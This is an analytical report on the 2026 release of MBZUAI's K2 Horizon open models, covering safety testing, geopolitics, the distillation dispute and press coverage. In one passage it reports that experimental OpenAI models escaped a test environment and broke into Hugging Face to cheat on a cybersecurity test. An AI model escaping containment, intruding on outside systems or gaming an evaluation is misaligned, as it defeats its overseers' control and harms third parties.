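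The K2 Team did not test for risks from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or for deception and persuasion, so the argument is hard to settle for these weapons. Google tested its open-weight Gemma 3 models' knowledge of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear hazards and judged it to be low, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Google also said it would share models only when it was confident that the benefits significantly outweighed the foreseeable risks. This general principle sets no measurable limit, but neither MBZUAI's launch announcement nor the K2 Horizon technical report includes even a principle of this kind.

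IFM does not appear to have published any safety assessment of K2 Horizon before releasing it. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* says that IFM tested the earlier model's safety before release, but the K2 Horizon announcement doesn't mention safety tests. The K2 Team published its safety tests in November, two months after the flagship's weights went online. Its description of the agent test cites software documentation that the team consulted on 21 September, so it was still working on the test, or at least on the write-up, after the release.

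The flagship's weak results in expert science make it less likely to give serious help with weapons, but they don't replace testing whether it can. Outsiders can now run such tests. If they find a serious danger, IFM can warn people and take down its own files, but other copies will remain in use.

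## Between closed American labs and Chinese open-weight developers

In late 2026, the strongest language models available to rent come from American companies, and the strongest available to download come from China. K2 Horizon scores below the leaders of both groups. Its advantages are that IFM has published far more about how it made the models, and that they come from a third country. These advantages matter most when another supplier fails its users, as one did in June 2026.

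### What each supplier offers

| | Closed American models | Chinese open-weight models | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8 27B, GLM-5.3 | All six models |
| Weights | Stay with the developer | Free to download | Free to download |
| Training data | Secret | Mostly secret | Most of the pre-training text, but little from later stages |
| Code | Secret | Usually enough to run the model, plus papers on methods | Code for training, data preparation and testing |
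| Licence | Terms of service, which usually restrict using outputs to build competitors | Differs from model to model | Apache 2.0 |
| Who can cut off access | The developer or the US government, at any time | Nobody, for downloaded copies; Beijing or Washington could restrict new versions and hosting | Nobody, for downloaded copies; IFM could stop releasing new versions, and hosts could withdraw |
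| Whose law applies | American law, plus the user's own | The user's own; Chinese law binds the developer | The user's own; Emirati law binds IFM, and American law binds its Californian office |

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed online.

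The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Access returned at the end of June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before. Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release.

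An Emirati ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model within hours and had no say in when it returned. The ministry could have switched to an older Claude model, but a system tuned for one model often needs new instructions and tests before it works well with another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Before the order, the UAE had mainly worried about chip licences.

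Downloaded models do not carry this risk. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts K2 Horizon's files, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes what followed. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The model processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would normally take days, and the sensitive records never left the company.

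K2 Horizon's flagship can also run on a private server, so it suits the same kind of work. But GLM-5.2 scored higher on most of the tests run on both models, so a company in an emergency would probably choose GLM-5.2.

The weak point of Chinese models is that new ones may stop being available abroad. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on them, and suggested that it would not long tolerate the release of powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove. Existing copies would keep working, but a company that counted on a better model every few months would have to find another supplier. IFM has made no binding promise to keep releasing models either. The Apache licence covers what IFM has already released and does not oblige it to publish its next model.

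Some governments also avoid Chinese models on principle. Many Western and some Asian governments have banned their officials from using DeepSeek, citing data privacy, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The privacy risk comes mainly from DeepSeek's own app and API, which send the user's text to the company. A copy on a ministry's own servers does not need to send anything to China. An Emirati model would still be easier to defend, since a minister may not want to explain this distinction to parliament.

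Researchers gain the most from K2 Horizon because they can search much of its training text to find where a mistake came from. A company that only wants good answers at a low price has little use for this and will usually do better with a Chinese or a closed model.

### How MBZUAI describes its position

MBZUAI distinguishes K2 Horizon from both closed American models and Chinese open-weight ones. At the launch, Eric Xing said that progress in AI depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API". He was criticizing closed models. IFM's partners also sell access to K2 Horizon through an API, but its users can choose whether to use it that way.

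MBZUAI contrasted its approach with that of open-weight developers, saying that publishing code, data and recipes went "well beyond the 'open weights' dialogue" of recent weeks. In a remark published by tbreak, Xing said, "Open source is much more than open weights." He argued that science works when others can see the data and reproduce the result.

The university had already divided the field this way in *K2-V2*, its article of December 2025, which distinguished closed models, Chinese open-weight models and a handful of fully open ones. A chart of performance and openness showed K2-V2 near the top, away from both larger groups. The university called the model "the only high-performance open model in the West".

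That claim was untrue if "open" meant open-weight, since OpenAI had released GPT-OSS-120B four months earlier, and it ignored Olmo if "open" meant fully open. A state university in Abu Dhabi was also counting itself as part of the West. The article addressed developers who rely on Chinese models but cannot inspect how those models were made, and offered them an alternative from the American side.

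### The open-weights debate of summer 2026

The "dialogue" that MBZUAI mentioned was an argument in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. It began on 16 July, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and independent testers placed it close to the best American models. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of copying American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

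Senior officials had been discussing measures including a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

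Other technology companies objected in an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). They argued that downloadable models increase competition, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights, but said that closed models are also dangerous because a few suppliers become single points of failure. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models, and thought that concern about such limits was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

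OpenAI and Google signed after the first wave, which left Anthropic as the best-known company that had not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals or hostile armies. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

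Amodei disagreed mainly with the assumption of the letter's signatories that wide access to powerful models helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He thought biology might be an exception, because a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted tests to settle the question before a developer releases a model. IFM published its safety tests two months after K2 Horizon's release and did not test for biological risks, so a rule requiring such tests before release could have delayed the flagship. But Amodei also supported exempting less capable models, including those from universities, and K2 Horizon might well have qualified.

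In early August, the Trump administration published an AI framework based on voluntary cooperation with developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models. The administration had still not decided what to do about Chinese models when IFM released K2 Horizon on 3 September.

MBZUAI was right that this debate was about something narrower than full openness. The letter's signatories wanted people to be free to download and modify models. They asked governments to invest in shared data sets, but did not ask developers to publish their own training data. K2 Horizon nevertheless depends on the same freedom to download and modify models. Amazon and Nebius, two of its four hosting partners, signed the letter, as did Hugging Face and foreign companies such as Mistral, SAP and Sakana AI. MBZUAI and G42 did not sign it.

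### Who else is in the middle

K2 Horizon is one of several alternatives to closed American models and Chinese open-weight models. American developers that release weights include OpenAI, with GPT-OSS, and Thinking Machines, with Inkling. Nvidia's Nemotron and the Allen Institute's Olmo come with training data as well. An organisation that wants an open model but cannot use a Chinese one therefore has several American options.

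Other governments have adopted strategies similar to the UAE's. Their projects include Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus, Europe's OpenEuroLLM and Japan's LLM-jp. South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models, and in January 2026 it dropped the one led by Naver Cloud, whose model reused a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. K2 Horizon would pass a test that ruled out foreign weights, because IFM trained all the weights itself. But much of its training text came from foreign models, which such a test would not cover.

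The Chinese developers are also less secretive than MBZUAI suggested in 2025, when it wrote that their models "reveal almost nothing about how they were built". They regularly publish detailed papers on their methods. IFM has benefited from this, since the K2 Team borrowed design choices from Qwen3 and DeepSeek. However, the Chinese companies rarely publish their training data.

K2 Horizon is a large model from a supplier outside the United States and China, and most of its training text is available. Apertus is as independent of both countries but much smaller, Nemotron 3 Ultra is larger but American, and Olmo is more open but smaller still. For the few buyers who need all three features, K2 Horizon may be the only choice in late 2026.

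### The distillation dispute

Five days after K2 Horizon's release, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying from American models on an industrial scale. IFM used models from three of those companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, as teachers. The other three were MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accept that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a legitimate technique. They object to how the Chinese companies got the answers:

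- They bought access through "transfer stations", middlemen who hide where a customer is, because American companies do not sell to China.
- Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.
- When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.
- They tried to extract the models' reasoning, which providers usually hide.

The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens in this way from late 2024 onwards, breaching the providers' terms of use. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they say leaves out the cost of the data it took. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

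American labs had already reported unauthorised access to their models. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

Some of the advisory's details are less convincing. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. They also list GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and use, among the models Moonshot distilled. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies did not check every entry carefully.

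It is also unclear how much distillation contributed. Uren cites Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not think copying could explain Kimi K3's performance, although he had every reason to blame it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thought the effect of distillation was overstated. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, and The Next Web points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this does not mean the government directed it.

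China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September that the allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies' own reports describe training on the outputs of Chinese models. It also said it was unfair for the terms of American services to exclude whole countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

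The ministry was right about American companies. Nvidia's public training data, for example, includes text written by Alibaba's Qwen models. But Alibaba had published those models for anyone to download, while Anthropic had barred Chinese customers from using Claude. The ministry did not address the fake accounts. The research centre CSET noticed a similar tension in an earlier ministry statement about Kimi K3, which denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everybody does it (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* includes the text). American AI companies are also open to criticism over their training data, since authors and artists are suing them for using copyrighted work without permission.

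The agencies recommend that American providers look for new accounts with very heavy use and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers, which could also affect honest customers. A foreign ministry that moved a large service onto Claude or GPT might fit that pattern, and could not easily tell if its answers had become worse. An organisation that runs K2 Horizon or Kimi K3 on its own servers avoids this risk.

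### How IFM's use of teacher models differs

IFM also trained on other models' outputs, and on far more than the "billions of tokens" in the advisory. The important difference is how it got them. Suppose two laboratories each want a million worked maths solutions. One opens hundreds of accounts under false names and collects the solutions from Claude, whose terms forbid this. The other downloads GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI published under the Apache licence, and generates them on its own chips. The two sets of solutions may look much the same, but only the first laboratory has deceived anyone or broken a contract.

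In its maths and code pipelines, IFM worked like the second laboratory. It used GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, both under the Apache licence, and the K2 Team identify the model that generated each collection. The companies behind the July letter made the same distinction, defending distillation as a widely used technique and separating it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

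The later stages of training are less straightforward because they relied on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers taken from Fable 5, some of what K2 Horizon learned from Kimi K3 came indirectly from Claude. IFM did not agree to Anthropic's terms when it used Kimi, so it probably broke no contract with Anthropic. But the State Department has already cabled its diplomats to warn other governments about models "distilled from US proprietary AI models", according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. An official could read that phrase broadly enough to include K2 Horizon.

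American sanctions would be a more practical problem. The Entity List, the trade blacklist that Bessent mentioned, limits what exporters may send to a company, so adding Moonshot to it would not by itself stop IFM from downloading Moonshot's models. Treasury sanctions can forbid Americans from dealing with a company at all. IFM has a laboratory in California and uses Amazon's cloud, so such sanctions might force it to stop using new Kimi models there if lawyers thought that downloading free weights counted as dealing with Moonshot.

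It is also unclear how a ban on Chinese models would treat models descended from them. The Atlantic Council has asked what would happen to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. K2 Horizon is further removed than either, since it contains no Chinese weights and its only link to Chinese models is that it was trained on text they generated.

IFM at least disclosed that it had used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as teachers. It named them in November, two months after the agencies had accused their makers. A closed developer could have used the same models without disclosing it.

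### Three readings of Emirati policy

#### Hedging between the powers

In 2025, Datamation's *UAE AI Model K2 Think Rivals ChatGPT in Global Race* described the UAE as a bridge between the United States and China that uses open releases to work with both. On this reading, K2 Horizon is insurance for the UAE, which buys American chips and owns part of OpenAI but also keeps a team that can build a model if either country cuts it off. The case for such insurance grew stronger in 2026, when Washington switched off Fable 5 for foreigners and Beijing considered limiting its own companies' releases. IFM's mix of American and Chinese teachers also fits this reading.

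The UAE does not appear to be hedging between the United States and China in its choice of hardware. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment, and the UAE has accepted American conditions on who may use its data centres. A country that was hedging would want a second source of chips, but the UAE has moved away from China, the only plausible one.

#### Alignment with Washington, with an open showcase

The UAE may instead have sided with the United States and be using K2 Horizon to show what it brings to the partnership. MBZUAI's phrase "in the West" and its description of K2-V2 as an alternative to Chinese systems support this interpretation. A Financial Times headline also presented K2 Think as a way to counter Chinese rivals.

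Washington has reasons to welcome such a partner. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models at home would hand leadership in open models to other countries. Just Security has published a similar argument that if the United States shut down its own open models, the rest of the world would turn to Chinese ones. A friendly government that gives away a large model trained on American chips would help prevent that at no cost to American taxpayers.

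But the UAE used Moonshot's newest model as a teacher while the White House was accusing Moonshot of theft, which an entirely loyal ally would probably not have done. Americans don't fully trust the UAE either. Built In's article on K2 Think noted concerns about the country's motives and the security risks of working with it.

#### An alternative for countries without laboratories

Xing gave the most generous explanation at the launch, saying that a technology as important as AI should be "built with the world, not kept from it". Just Security's contributors observe that most governments and universities will never have the resources of a large AI company. With K2 Horizon, a ministry in a poorer country gets a model, much of its training text and the software to adapt it, under a licence with almost no conditions. It does not have to trust Washington, Beijing or even Abu Dhabi, because it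 can run the model on its own machines and inspect much of the data.

However, such a ministry can already download Qwen3.8 27B, which scores higher than the flagship on most shared tests and needs far less hardware. K2 Horizon's published data would help if the ministry wanted to train the model further without damaging its existing skills, but language coverage matters more for many countries. IFM's multilingual text covers 17 languages, and a country whose language is not among them would have to collect most of its own data.

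#### What would tell them apart

The three aims can coexist, and different people in Abu Dhabi may hold different ones, but in a conflict they would lead to different decisions. If Washington imposed sanctions on Moonshot, a government that had sided with the United States would have IFM drop Kimi as a teacher at once, perhaps before anyone asked. A hedging government would try to keep using Kimi outside the United States or prepare its own replacement. It would also use K2 Horizon in important public services, because an untested fallback may fail when it is needed.

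Evidence for the third reading would have to include foreign ministries or universities building services on K2 Horizon with IFM's help, for example in adding their languages or paying for computing time. As of early December 2026, no foreign government appears to have announced such a project. The reading would also be more convincing if IFM kept publishing its data once it had a model good enough to sell.

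For now, the evidence for alignment with the United States is the strongest, because it consists of costly decisions about chips, investment and Chinese equipment. The evidence for hedging is mostly IFM's choice of teacher models, and a simpler explanation for that choice is that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were among the best models IFM could download.

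## How officials and the press presented the release

MBZUAI presented K2 Horizon as a national success, but there is little sign that the government promoted it as it had a smaller model a year earlier. The first news reports mostly repeated the university's claims. Only one of eight early reports shows that the journalist tried to open the training data.

### What the university said

MBZUAI's broadest claim in its announcement is that K2 Horizon "cements the UAE's leadership" in building advanced AI systems. MBZUAI doesn't attribute this claim to any official or expert. It credits "national institutions" with developing these systems and sharing them with the world.

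Eric Xing linked openness to the country more directly, saying the release reflected "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". Hector Liu promised developers that they could "verify every claim we make along the way". Outsiders can test Liu's promise by opening the files, but there is no agreed measure of "leadership".

The announcement quotes only Xing and Liu. It says IFM's three offices place "frontier model development in the UAE" while drawing talent from elsewhere, but it quotes no engineer from the Abu Dhabi office.

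MBZUAI promoted K2 Think V2 as "fully sovereign" in January, but the September announcement doesn't use the word "sovereign". MBZUAI has not explained the change, though "developed by national institutions" is easier to defend for a model trained on so much foreign-made text.

IFM also issued its own statement, which left out the national theme. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi institute releases six fully open-source AI models* (2026) follows that statement and quotes Xing calling the release "open science". It makes no claim about the UAE's leadership or about the largest release in history. According to Cornelißen, IFM's launch post used a different superlative, calling the models "the first fully open model fleet for agents".

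Xing gave a third account in an interview for Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). He said IFM wanted to set "a reference point" for truly open releases and to show policymakers and regulators that an open model can also perform well. The message was timely because Washington was still deciding what to do about Chinese open-weight models.

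The three accounts are compatible but suit different audiences. Emirati readers learn that their country is a leader, developers learn what the download contains, and regulators hear an argument against restricting open models.

### What the government said

MBZUAI is a public university and the head of a state fund chairs its board, so its statements carry some official weight, but they don't commit the government to anything. Neither the announcement nor any of the eight reports quotes a minister or board member.

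K2 Think had a very different launch. On 7 September 2025 the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, personally endorsed it. A statement on his website, *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifa’s contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025), called it "the world's most advanced open-source reasoning model". The National (2025) noted that the date was the birthday of the late president, Sheikh Khalifa, and cited the state news agency, WAM.

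The president had endorsed a model built on Alibaba's weights, but he is not known to have endorsed K2 Horizon, the larger family of models that IFM trained from scratch. Officials may have praised K2 Horizon in speeches or posts that these reports did not cover, so the only safe conclusion is that the state gave it less prominence.

The anniversary may explain part of the difference, because it gave the president an occasion to speak. The government also had other AI news that week. The Emirati site 24.ae's report on K2 Horizon, *الإمارات تطلق أضخم حزمة نماذج AI مفتوحة بالكامل في العالم* (2026), links to news that the Cabinet had approved an AI system to advise it and that the government's AI office had arranged a free one-year subscription to Google's AI tools for university students.

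With this offer, the government promoted Google's Gemini, a closed American product, in the same week that MBZUAI criticised technology available only through an API. The offer doesn't show that officials thought little of their own university's model, because students can use Gemini in a browser straight away, whereas somebody has to host K2 Horizon first.

### Eight reports compared

The eight reports appeared between 3 and 6 September. Five came from Emirati outlets or an international news agency:

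- Combs wrote for The National, an English-language newspaper in Abu Dhabi.
- Al Bayan is an Arabic newspaper in Dubai.
- Emarat Al Youm, also in Dubai, ran Bayoumi's *«جامعة محمد بن زايد» تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي للعالم* (2026) in its education section.
- 24.ae wrote in Arabic for a general audience.
- Reuters supplied its story to news sites around the world.

The other three were Cornelißen's article for the German site KIberblick, a report by the American financial site 24/7 Wall St., and Goodtech's *K2 Horizon : Abou Dabi publie six modèles d'IA 100 % open source* (2026), from a French site about open technology.

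| Outlet | Actor in the headline | Claim to be the "largest" | Availability of the data | Outsider quoted | National strategy or foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The National | "UAE's AI university" | Fact in the headline, attributed in the text | No sign of a check | None | UAE's ambitions, American partners |
| Reuters | An Abu Dhabi institute | Absent | No sign of a check | None | UAE as an AI hub, Chinese and American developers |
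| Al Bayan | The university | Fact | No sign of a check | None | UAE's leadership |
| Emarat Al Youm | The university | Fact | No sign of a check | None | UAE's leadership |
| 24.ae | The UAE | Fact | No sign of a check | None | UAE's leadership |
| KIberblick | None, only the models | Absent | Checked | None | OpenAI's new model, as a contrast |
| Goodtech | K2 Horizon; Abu Dhabi in the page title | Absent | Described as downloadable | None | Large proprietary models |
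| 24/7 Wall St. | MBZUAI | Absent | Not mentioned | Artificial Analysis | Pressure on American prices |

The eight reports compared here are too few to represent the world's press, and they were not chosen at random. They leave out television, most social media and many languages. Al Bayan, Emarat Al Youm and 24.ae evidently worked from the same official translation, since they use an identical Arabic sentence to say that the release cements the UAE's leadership. The eight reports are therefore not independent judgements. Comparing them can show how a claim changed from one text to another, but not what share of journalists believed it.

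#### The largest in the world

MBZUAI's headline referred to the largest fully open *models* in history, but its text referred to the largest fully open *release*. The claims differ slightly because a family of six models could be the largest release without containing the largest model.

Combs was more careful than the university. He wrote that MBZUAI had released what it "describes as one of the largest" fully open models, which both attributes the claim and weakens it. The headline above his article did neither, saying that the university was introducing the "world's largest" models and putting quotation marks only around "fully open".

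24.ae made the strongest claims. Its headline said the UAE itself had launched the world's largest package of fully open models. A subheading dropped "fully" and called K2 Horizon the largest release of open AI models in history. Omitting that word makes a debatable claim false, because Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than all six K2 Horizon models combined.

The boast about size was also new. A year earlier, The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) reported that the university hoped smarter design, and not only size, would define the future of AI. That headline set K2 Think against OpenAI and DeepSeek. Combs mentions OpenAI only among the companies that have invested or formed partnerships in the UAE, and does not mention DeepSeek. The two articles show how easily a small model can be promoted as efficient and a big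 one as the biggest, though they can't establish a change in editorial policy.

#### Ownership and official texts

Al Bayan and Emarat Al Youm belong to the Dubai government's media company, Dubai Media. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the UAE's vice-president and the president's brother, owns The National through International Media Investments. These newspapers have little reason to embarrass a national university, and the law against damaging the reputation of state institutions gives their journalists another reason to be cautious.

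The wording of these early reports seems to have depended at least as much on which official statement an editor had as on who owned the newspaper. Aletihad is a state-owned newspaper in Abu Dhabi, but it attributed the technical claims to IFM and made no claim about national leadership. It had received, or chosen, the plainer of the two official texts.

Some coverage from outside the Emirates also repeated claims about the release uncritically. Goodtech's pages disclose no Emirati connection, and its menu links to products from Linagora, a French open-source software company. It welcomed the release as the end of "black boxes", and its headline translates Xing's remark that open source is much more than open weights.

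#### The data

Reuters attributed the contents of the release to Xing but also stated without attribution that IFM had released the models "together with the data and methods used to build them". On 4 September Goodtech told readers that they could freely download the weights and associated data sets, but said it expected IFM to publish the post-training code soon.

Cornelißen tried to open the linked data sets that same day and failed. Some other training data was already online, so Goodtech was not entirely wrong. But only Cornelißen gave readers a way to repeat the check. He fairly concluded that the announcement promised more than had yet been delivered, but that the release was not a fraud. He advised anyone choosing K2 Horizon for its reproducibility to look at the files first.

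Cornelißen wrote that no independent measurements existed yet, although Artificial Analysis had published its score the previous morning. 24/7 Wall St. reported that score but called the release "open weights" and did not mention the training data. Readers would have needed both articles to learn the independent score and what IFM had left out.

#### Arabic and speed

None of the three Arabic reports covers how well K2 Horizon works in Arabic, and MBZUAI's announcement doesn't mention the language. According to Cornelißen, who was looking for German, the cards of five of the six models listed only English as a supported language, and the smallest model's card listed English and Chinese. IFM did train the models on Arabic text, so they may still be able to write it. How well an Emirati model handles Arabic is an obvious question for an Emirati newspaper to ask, but it is easy to overlook when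 the official announcement doesn't mention Arabic.

The September announcement said that generating several tokens in parallel made the models roughly three times as fast, and news outlets repeated the figure without testing it. 24.ae and Goodtech stated it as fact, while Aletihad attributed it to IFM. In November, the K2 Team gave the gain as "up to 2.2x". IFM may have measured the earlier figure under different conditions, but the reports did not say what they were.

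#### Prices in America

24/7 Wall St. treated the release as financial news. It argued that a free model from a laboratory outside the United States puts pressure on the prices of closed American models, especially for agentic work. It added that the cost pressure would fall mainly on cloud companies and sellers of API access, because someone still has to pay for the chips.

The general argument is reasonable, but K2 Horizon is a weak example of it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were already free to download and scored well above it, so most of the pressure on prices existed before 3 September. OpenAI does not seem to have been very worried, since it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for its new model. That is more than 30 times the typical price of a large open-weight model, but customers who need the strongest model available will apparently pay it.

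### How the story changed as it travelled

The Express Tribune in Pakistan carried the Reuters story, as did the website of an American radio station, where it ran under Marchandon's byline. Both kept the agency's wording, while other sites rewrote it.

Al-Montasaf Net's *أبوظبي تطلق 6 نماذج ذكاء اصطناعي مفتوحة المصدر بالكامل* (2026), from Yemen, kept the contrast with Chinese developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. But its headline named "Abu Dhabi" instead of the institute, as if the emirate had released the models. Reuters had described a push by the UAE "to establish itself as a global AI hub". Without needing official pressure, Al-Montasaf Net made this more flattering by writing that the UAE is working to consolidate its position as a leading global centre, which implies that it already is one.

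SUN MEDIA's Taiwanese report *EleutherAI 發布業界最大開源 AI 模型艦隊 助推全球研發* (2026) credited the release to EleutherAI, an unrelated research group known for its own open models, instead of the Institute of Foundation Models. It repeated the mistake throughout, calling Xing the founder of EleutherAI and Liu the director of its Silicon Valley laboratory, though it described the models mostly correctly. This kind of error hurts a country seeking a reputation in AI, because readers learn about the achievement but remember the wrong name. The institute's name is generic in English and even easier to overlook in translation.

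The newsletter Middle East AI News wrote that the release cements the UAE's strategy of building "sovereign" AI systems, using a word that MBZUAI had dropped. The university had instead claimed leadership in building "frontier-grade" systems. The newsletter names MBZUAI as its source and says it used AI to help write and edit the article. The word "sovereign" probably came from the language of earlier K2 releases, which the same article summarises.

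### Attention beside GPT-6 Astra

IFM released K2 Horizon on the same day that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model. IFM promoted access to its model, while OpenAI emphasized restraint and said it would begin offering Astra to selected customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to become the company's top priority at this level of capability, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report based on AFP.

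Cornelißen wrote that OpenAI's news drew more attention but that K2 Horizon was the more interesting release of the week. In his view, Astra showed what was currently possible, while K2 Horizon showed what a company could run for itself. He thought the latter mattered more to most teams because it affects their budgets and how they handle data. OpenAI had switched Astra off by default for business customers until an administrator approved it.

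A second large story, Nvidia's announced plan to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, directly concerned open models. Nvidia makes chips used for K2 Horizon, and Hugging Face is the main place to download the model. Both 24.ae and 24/7 Wall St. reported the deal, but neither connected it with K2 Horizon.

The available numbers suggest a modest response from developers:

- When 24/7 Wall St. recorded it, Artificial Analysis' post about the flagship had 71 likes, 8 reposts and 2 replies.
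- The same page showed 465 reposts of the Hugging Face chief executive's announcement of the Nvidia deal.
- A day after the release, each K2 Horizon model had between 151 and 220 downloads on Hugging Face, according to Cornelißen, or about 900 to 1,300 for the whole family.

These figures are rough. The site may have recorded the posts at different times after publication, and a post about a multibillion-dollar takeover interests many people who will never download a model. The figures show that K2 Horizon didn't cause an immediate rush, but one day of downloads is too little to judge its later use, since companies may take weeks to test the software.

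### The quiet November report

The technical report of 16 November was more restrained than the launch announcement. In its abstract, the K2 Team describe the models as leading or "competitive with strong open models of their size" on agentic and coding tests. The abstract doesn't mention the UAE or claim that the release is the largest in history. It emphasises the methods for producing training data, which the team call the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose.

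The report appears to have attracted little press coverage. All eight news reports in the comparison date from the first week of September, so they do not cover later developments. Cornelißen's article came out before IFM published most of the missing material, and Al Bayan's does not tell readers that part of the training data was still unavailable.

The November report also named the Chinese and American models that had generated much of the training text, and it included the first safety results. These details complicate the national story most, but journalists writing in September could not have known them. IFM disclosed them ten weeks after K2 Horizon's release, when the press was covering other news.
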